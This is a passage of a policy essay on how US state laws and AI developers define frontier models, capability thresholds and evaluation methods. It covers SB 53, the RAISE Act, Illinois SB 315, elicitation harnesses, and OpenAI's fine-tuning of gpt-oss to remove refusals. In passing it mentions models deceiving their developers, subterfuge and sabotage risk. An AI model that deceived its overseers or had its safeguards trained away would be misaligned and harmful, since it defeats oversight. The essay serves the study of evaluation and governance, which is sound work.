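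The bill's sponsors had removed most of this by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, and attributed them to opposition concerns. The sponsors had merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

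Under the final law, reaching a capability threshold is no longer a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a large developer's model reaches a dangerous threshold during training, California may first learn of it from an internal-use summary or from the transparency report at release.

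The sponsors also removed a provision in the July version of the bill that would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, possibly based on capability. The law instead requires the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Counsel Stack (2025) lists only the original 2025 enactment for the section on duties, so the legislature does not appear to have amended that section since.

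### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began with a different trigger, which would have applied both thresholds to the model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the bill first covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

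The amended definitions in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match California's almost word for word. They no longer include the $100 million training cost, and they apply the $500 million revenue threshold to the company. New York requires a large frontier developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This difference may give a New York regulator slightly better grounds to reject a vague framework. New York's regulator also has more power because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act.

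Hochul's memorandum also allows a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party to describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This implies that an outsider's modification does not by itself end the original developer's duty to report.

Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the signed act. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states' laws, but its exception to "deploy" also covers access given mainly for research. Giving an academic group access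 to study a frontier model's internal workings would clearly fall within that exception in Illinois. In the other two states, the developer would have to argue that the study counted as evaluation.

| Point | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315, engrossed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit covered | Frontier models and the companies that train them | As in California | As in California |
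| Trigger for the model | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California |
| Trigger for the heavier duties | Company and affiliates with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| What counts as deployment | Third-party access, unless mainly for development or evaluation | As in California | As in California, but access mainly for research is also exempt |
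| Who sets capability thresholds | The large developer, in its framework | The large developer, "in detail" | The large developer, from 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency agrees to |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
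| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

In the Illinois audit, the auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. The auditor does not have to give an opinion on whether the capability thresholds are low enough, so a company that set a very high threshold and followed its framework could pass.

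Illinois also registers companies rather than individual models. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee.

### Federal law and the state thresholds

These state definitions matter nationally because developers can hardly avoid all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (July 2026) that the three laws had effectively set a national compliance standard, which suggests that no federal statute had displaced them by then.

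The Trump administration is promoting comprehensive federal legislation to replace the patchwork of state laws (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* also mentions an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, so the state thresholds stand unless Congress or a court displaces them.

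The states have partly prepared for a federal rule. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois goes further and treats a developer as complying with the state act to the extent that the developer meets a designated federal standard, but that standard must include independent audits. None of these provisions would align the states' definition of a frontier model with a federal definition that used a different trigger.

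### Two earlier tests based on capability

Before the states settled on compute and revenue, American policymakers tried to define covered models by what they could be made to do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 covered models that showed dangerous abilities or could easily be modified to show them. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model, so the order would have treated Fable and Mythos alike.

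Applied seriously, that test would have required a developer to switch off its model's filters, train away the refusals, add tools, and see what the model could do. It would also have required a definition of "easily", since fine-tuning that takes a specialist team a month may be easy for a government but out of reach for a lone criminal. In practice, the order's reporting duty depended on compute. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois later adopted the same reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and the states kept its compute threshold but not its broader definition.

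An early draft of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), dated 8 April 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect them to match the performance of a 10^26-operation model from 2024. As training became more efficient, this second condition would have covered models that reached that performance with less compute, which a fixed compute threshold would miss.

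The developer of such a model then had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications, including further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. Hazardous capabilities included enabling mass-casualty weapons, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

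Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could already make the determination. It could if the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe, and had no greater general capability. (The EU code's comparison with "similarly safe or safer models" is much the same.) The developer had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't make the determination, it could still train the model, but first it had to secure the weights, build a way to shut the model down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and consider the determination again. If it still couldn't make the determination, it needed safeguards before release, and could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

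The determination therefore worked as an exemption for the original model, and the developer had the burden of proof. "Derivative models", which included copies, modified versions and products that combined the model with other software, needed no determination of their own, but the original developer had to take account of the harm they might do. This is close to classifying the weights by their worst-case use.

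The test's weakness was that it required developers to show that a model lacked dangerous abilities. When testers fail to draw out such an ability, the model may lack it, or the testers may not be skilled enough. Frontier developers would have found it especially hard to rule out what experts might later achieve with tools that did not exist yet, and the threat of a perjury charge would have discouraged optimistic answers. Most of these developers would probably have accepted the full duties instead, in which case the test would have exempted mainly models well behind the best.

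According to the committee's account, the bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom required developers to assess before deployment whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment or used sensitive data.

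Those objections apply at least as well to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It also selects models by training compute, regardless of where customers use them. The main difference is that SB 53 requires disclosure and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Compute is easier to accept as a rough measure when crossing the threshold means publishing documents than when it can mean withholding a product.

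The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also gives some indication of why legislators moved away from capability definitions. Under the draft, the Attorney General, when revising the scope, would have had to favour simple definitions that developers could apply before training and outsiders could verify. Compute thresholds are known for these advantages. SB 1047's positive safety determination largely lacked them, since an outsider could have checked a developer's conclusion only by repeating much of the testing.

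## How the minimum capability is set, and for which user

The state laws leave each large developer to set its own capability thresholds, so the working definitions are in documents the companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post introducing the third version of the company's safety framework, explains the original idea as if-then commitments, in which the developer brings in stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability. Each commitment needs a minimum capability, meaning the least ability that counts as reaching the threshold. "Able to help make a biological weapon" is too loose, since a good textbook helps a little. A drafter has to specify the user, the amount of help, and a baseline, meaning what that user could have done without the model.

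### From a harm scenario to a test

A developer can set the minimum capability by working backwards from the harm. The developer describes how someone might cause the harm, finds the step where such people now fail, works out what help would get them past it, and builds a proxy test for whether a model can give that help. Koessler and colleagues, who recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, call the map from risk factors to harm a risk model. Google DeepMind describes a similar method in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which is to identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then determine the minimum capability it would need to play a role in one.

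A person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and release a known biological agent can find much of the theory in public sources. Practical laboratory work is more likely to stop them, because procedures fail for reasons the written instructions don't mention and a beginner can't tell what went wrong. An experienced colleague often could, so the help that matters is advice about as good as that colleague's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet SB 53 and the EU code, describes this kind of help in its examples for the middle tier of weapons risk. In those examples, the user gets information comparable to a conversation with an expert and good enough to troubleshoot successfully.

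Testers question the model because they can't run the most direct test, which would be to have beginners make a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests that cover five stages, from the first idea to releasing the weapon, and include troubleshooting the laboratory work. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendation.

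The remaining question is how much the model must help. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people with basic training make a serious attempt each year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If society will tolerate no more than 0.02 a year, the threshold is a model that doubles each person's chance. This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the prospect of expert advice tempted twenty people to try each year, the expected number of successes would reach 0.02 even if the model improved no one's chances.

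The published thresholds do not specify what share of users a model must enable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's lower biological threshold could refer to enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The objection is fair, but a precise figure would rest on guesses about how many people try and how often they fail. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that capability thresholds can encode a tolerance for risk implicitly. In practice, thresholds express this tolerance in words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which make it harder to see than a number would.

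The focus on obstacles also explains why some dangers have no threshold. OpenAI does not set one for nuclear weapons, partly because a would-be builder would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model could not supply even if it explained the physics perfectly. It dropped persuasion because the risk did not meet its criteria, which require, among other things, that the harm be severe, newly possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The EU code still requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation. OpenAI covers it in the governance framework without defining any levels, and argues that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

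### The wording of three developers' thresholds

OpenAI has two levels in each field. High means a significant increase in an existing kind of danger, and Critical means a new kind with no ready precedent. Anthropic's system cards use the label CB-1 for known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's thresholds and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

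| Threshold | Subject | Assumed user | Ability required | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Model | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables the novice to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Model, alone or connected to equipment | Expert, or nobody | Enabling a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle unaided | None stated |
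| OpenAI, High, cyber | Model | None stated | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Model, with tools | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devising and executing new kinds of attack | None stated |
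| Anthropic, CB-1 | AI system | Person or group with a basic technical background | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, a weapon of catastrophic potential | None stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | AI system | Well-resourced team | Replacing a world-leading specialist in developing and using a novel weapon | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, first weapons level | Model | Person or group with low to medium resources | Enough help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale | No year stated |

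Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the framework's wording may soon change.

OpenAI's thresholds describe a model, but OpenAI applies its framework to deployments. It tests a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address. Anthropic's thresholds refer to "AI systems". For weapons, this wording makes little practical difference, because Anthropic assesses the model weights that its products share. The wording matters more for a separate threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. That threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The same weights could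 meet it inside Anthropic's own training operation but not in a chat product. Whether a system meets this threshold therefore depends largely on usage, which Anthropic includes in its column heading, "Capability or usage threshold".

The assumed users range from a science graduate to a funded team. For CB-2, Anthropic assumes a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, trying to develop a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. States now appear mostly as potential thieves of the weights, but in 2025 they were also assumed users. In March of that year, Anthropic added a threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

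Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The previous wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Now the model must "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold still hold. The change could make the threshold easier to reach, because a richer team can do more with a given model, or harder, because replacing a specialist is more difficult than assisting a team that already has experts. On balance the new wording looks more demanding, and ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic made the judgement unilaterally.

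The baseline matters as much as the user. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools of 2021. This threshold gets easier to reach every year, since almost any good model is more useful than a 2021 search engine, and most new frontier models probably now count as High in biology. But a fixed year does capture gradual progress. If testers instead compared each model with the best one already on sale, small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model adding a "meaningful" amount. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but this would not change the level OpenAI assigns to its own model.

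If developers really derive the capability threshold from the harm they want to prevent, the size of that harm should affect the threshold too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework uses the lower figures from SB 53, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, yet its upper two tiers for weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical wording almost exactly. This is defensible for biology, because making an agent that kills 50 people may take much the same skill as making one that kills thousands. It is harder to defend for cyberattacks, because a model that falls short of OpenAI's description of its middle tier seems easily capable of causing a billion dollars in damage.

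### Showing an ability and ruling it out

A single success can be enough to show that a model has an ability. If it breaks into a realistic copy of a well-defended network without human help, and the testers have checked that it had not seen the solution before, there is little doubt that it has the ability. Ruling an ability out is much harder. The testers need to choose a task that any sufficiently capable model would manage, try seriously to bring out the model's best performance, and give it enough attempts.

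The two purposes call for different tests. An easy test is useful for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a model that fails basic questions about laboratory methods is unlikely to help a beginner fix a failed experiment. Passing such a test proves little, since someone can know the theory and still give poor advice. OpenAI makes this distinction in its governance framework. Failing some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. Passing a very hard test is strong evidence of the capability, but a model could fail it and still be dangerous.

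Repeated failure has a limit that one can calculate. If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the highest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time. For 30 failures in a row, they solve

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.095.

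Thirty failures in 30 trials are still consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10 percent. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 trials, all of them failures. Whether 10 percent is reassuring depends on how much a failed attempt sets the user back. Someone who could launch a software attack 20 times, with a 10 percent chance each time, would have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same rate would be far less useful to someone who needed weeks in a laboratory for each attempt.

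The calculation also applies only to the task the testers chose, with the prompts and tools they used, so thirty failures on one puzzle are weak evidence of how the model would do on another. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

As models improve, it becomes harder to rule out that they have crossed a capability threshold, because they start to pass the easy tests that earlier models failed. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such conclusions were getting harder to reach with confidence and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This makes wrongly deciding that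 a model is below the threshold somewhat less serious, since people outside the company still see an analysis of the risk.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The weakest step in the biological example is the last one, where answers to test questions are used as a proxy for practical help. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined that step by having novices do the laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people to work either with large language models or with the internet alone. The tasks together modelled a process for producing a virus. Hong and colleagues registered their plan beforehand, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

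Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 with the internet (6.6 percent) completed the whole process. Chance could easily explain the difference, but with only nine successes in total, the main result is also compatible with quite large effects. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95 percent interval for the language-model group's success rate of about a fifth to nearly three times the internet group's rate.

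On the separate tasks, the group with language models did better on four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in an unplanned analysis and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, so the trial could not show whether these models crossed the invented rule's threshold of double a beginner's chance. Small gains can also compound over several steps. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three steps, the combined gain would be about 2.7 times, although the trial's main result gives no sign of that.

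The study is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025, but weak evidence about models released since. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Anthropic assessed that the later Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. Users have also had another year to learn how to get good advice from models. The comparison group had the internet of 2025, which is probably more useful than OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, so even a precise result would not have shown directly whether a model met OpenAI's threshold. A trial like this also takes months, which is too long for a developer deciding whether to release a model next week.

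### Classifying as a precaution

Developers have responded to this uncertainty with precautionary classification, which means treating a model as over a threshold before establishing that it has crossed it. They usually say that they "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI describes the same practice in its governance framework and says it has done this even without direct evidence that a model had crossed a threshold.

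On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model meets the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Acting before it had confirmed this brought the company's response forward by 25 days.

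During those days, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research workloads were still on hold. The pause was still milder than the plain wording of the 2025 framework, under which OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may have considered its new controls adequate, or given "cannot rule out" less weight than a firm finding. A framework that relies on precautionary classification should state which applies, because the provisional stage is when a developer knows least about its model.

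Precaution sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, which controls the model and the tests and, under an ordinary rule, would gain from testing less thoroughly. The EU's compute presumption also treats a model as covered until the provider shows otherwise. But outsiders learn less from a precautionary label than from a finding, because they can't tell whether the model performed alarmingly well or the tests were too weak to settle anything. A company that applies the label to every new model no longer distinguishes between these cases.

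### The worst case and the realistic user

One objection to this approach is that worst-case assumptions will put almost every model above the threshold. An attacker with unlimited money, skill and patience could do great harm with an old model, or with only the books in a public library. If testers also assume that the attacker has perfect tools, and that failing to find a dangerous ability is no evidence that the model lacks it, no useful model could fall below the threshold.

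Comparing the model with a baseline answers part of the question of which user to assume. The model makes the most difference to people who can carry out instructions but can't yet do without them, which is presumably why OpenAI and Anthropic both chose a user with a basic technical background for known weapons. The most skilled user is often the wrong one to assume, because an attacker who would have succeeded anyway gains nothing from the model. Someone with no technical background is also a poor choice, because they couldn't follow good advice.

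The assumed user must also be realistic. Anthropic limits CB-2 to teams that real attackers could plausibly assemble. OpenAI tries to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model with the best tools available now, not with tools that might exist later. California's SB 1047 was more exposed to the objection because developers also had to allow for later modifications. Even under demanding assumptions, OpenAI has still distinguished between models, placing GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical cyber threshold and Astra above it.

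The developer whose product is at stake usually still has to judge what kind of attacker is realistic, and there is little public evidence about how many people attempt such attacks or how competent they are. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety for this uncertainty. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests provide one, since they are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the critical level. Considering which attackers are realistic is also of little help with thresholds that assume no skilled user. If a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a one-line instruction, the attacker's competence hardly matters, and the remaining uncertainty is about who can access the model and what it is connected to.

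What counts as realistic also depends on how the developer plans to release the model. A customer using a chat product can try clever prompts, while someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain them. OpenAI therefore matches its tests to the access it expects outsiders to have, and would fine-tune a model during testing if it intended to publish the weights.

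## Elicitation: how testing effort changes the result

Once a developer has decided which attacker to assume, it still has to find out what that attacker could get from the model. A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out the most a model can do, so that they don't underestimate it. Because every score depends on the testing set-up as well as the model, the same weights can fall on either side of a capability threshold.

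### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the test set-up can change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported two best scores for Astra on the same day and the same set of games, 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another.

The two set-ups used different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long conversations so that Astra could keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

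| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to the score in the Standard harness but hardly mattered in the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the other harness scored 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. A tester who tried all six settings in the Standard harness might have felt thorough and still missed more than a third of the possible score. Spending more wouldn't have helped either, since every run in the Standard harness cost more than $26,000 and every run in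 the other cost less than $24,000.

OpenAI had met the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

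OpenAI looked for a fault in the test because the low score made a good model look bad. A developer whose model scores poorly on a test of weapons knowledge has much less reason to look for a fault in the test.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. TNW admits, for example, that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness. The adapter result is usually more relevant to a capability threshold, because an attacker has no reason to use a model with its memory switched off.

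### Prompts, tools and computation

The prompt is the easiest thing for testers to change. They can ask the model to plan before it answers, divide a task into steps, or follow a few solved examples. Since anyone can do this, a test without such prompts may underestimate what even an unskilled user would get from the model.

Testers can also give the model tools, such as a command line, a programming environment or web access. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, describes two kinds of agent software that testers can add. One leads a model through repeated rounds of work and correction, and the other has several copies of the model criticise one another. In a third ARC-AGI-3 set-up, where Astra could run its own code, it wrote map readers, search programs and planners for individual games.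 ARC Prize regards those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Joint performance is also the right thing to measure for most capability thresholds, because an attacker will have a computer to run such tools on.

The amount of computation a model can use during a task has become one of the most important influences on test results. Testers usually limit it by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the institute raised its cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task on a set of narrow cybersecurity challenges, the best models' time horizon at an 80 percent success rate rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

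A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the tasks that matter most. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. One of the institute's tests simulates an attack on a whole network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

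Newer models also gain more than older ones from a higher token limit. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that kept the same limit for several years for consistency would underestimate its newest model most.

Extra computation helps on some tasks but not others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Scores kept rising well past the usual budget in advanced mathematics and command-line tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. An attacker who breaks into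 a computer learns at once that the attack worked, while a beginner following laboratory advice may not know for weeks. If so, a low token limit will distort cyber results more than biological ones.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of completing an attack each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

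With 12 attempts, the chance is only about 22 percent. One group of testers could report that the model usually fails and another that it usually succeeds, even if they agree about the model.

The calculation assumes that failures are partly random. A model could also average 2 percent by always solving the same 2 tasks in 100 and never solving the rest, in which case a hundred attempts at each task would add nothing. Testers can tell which is happening by running every task several times. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can recognise a success. A hundred proposed laboratory procedures, two of which would work, are of little use to someone who can't tell which two.

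Testers have to choose between many short attempts and a few long ones, because both use the same token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over separate attempts helped most with plain questions and least where the model had to build on its earlier work in a software environment. They also let models submit up to 999 answers within a single attempt, sometimes telling them whether each answer was right. Resubmission improved results on all the benchmarks where they examined it. A test that accepts only the first answer doesn't reflect an attack on a network, where the attacker can try again after failing.

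### Training a model for harm before releasing it

Safeguards can completely hide an ability from testers. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It scored zero on one test of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Anyone with the weights and some skill could train it to stop refusing.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested for such changes by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The tests, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, specialised training data and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars, who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. The researchers all worked at OpenAI and used the company's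 own reinforcement-learning software, which few real attackers could match.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biological material and web browsing, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its High threshold, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

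Scores in biology rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biological tests, by a single point, and was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It was generally slightly better than the other open-weight models. In cybersecurity, the training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed because of problems such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

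Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released version would have been, but the fine-tuning dataset was fairly small and the agent software was simple. Nobody restored the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which a determined attacker might try to do. The comparison with o3, which was stronger, also doesn't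 show how far below the threshold the model was, and OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added, which is an error on the cautious side. But they also warn about relying on such comparisons at all, since a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter.

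### What an improvement is worth in training compute

Elicitation is also a problem for compute thresholds, which don't account for most of these methods. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring an improvement made after the main training run by how much more training compute would have produced the same gain.

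The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which you would have to multiply a model's training compute to reach the same benchmark score without the improvement. If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5 on at least some benchmarks, and several exceeded 20. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests, a gain of more than 20. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1 percent of its original training compute. Showing a model a few solved examples gave a gain of more than 26 on one language benchmark and required no training, though each answer took more computation.

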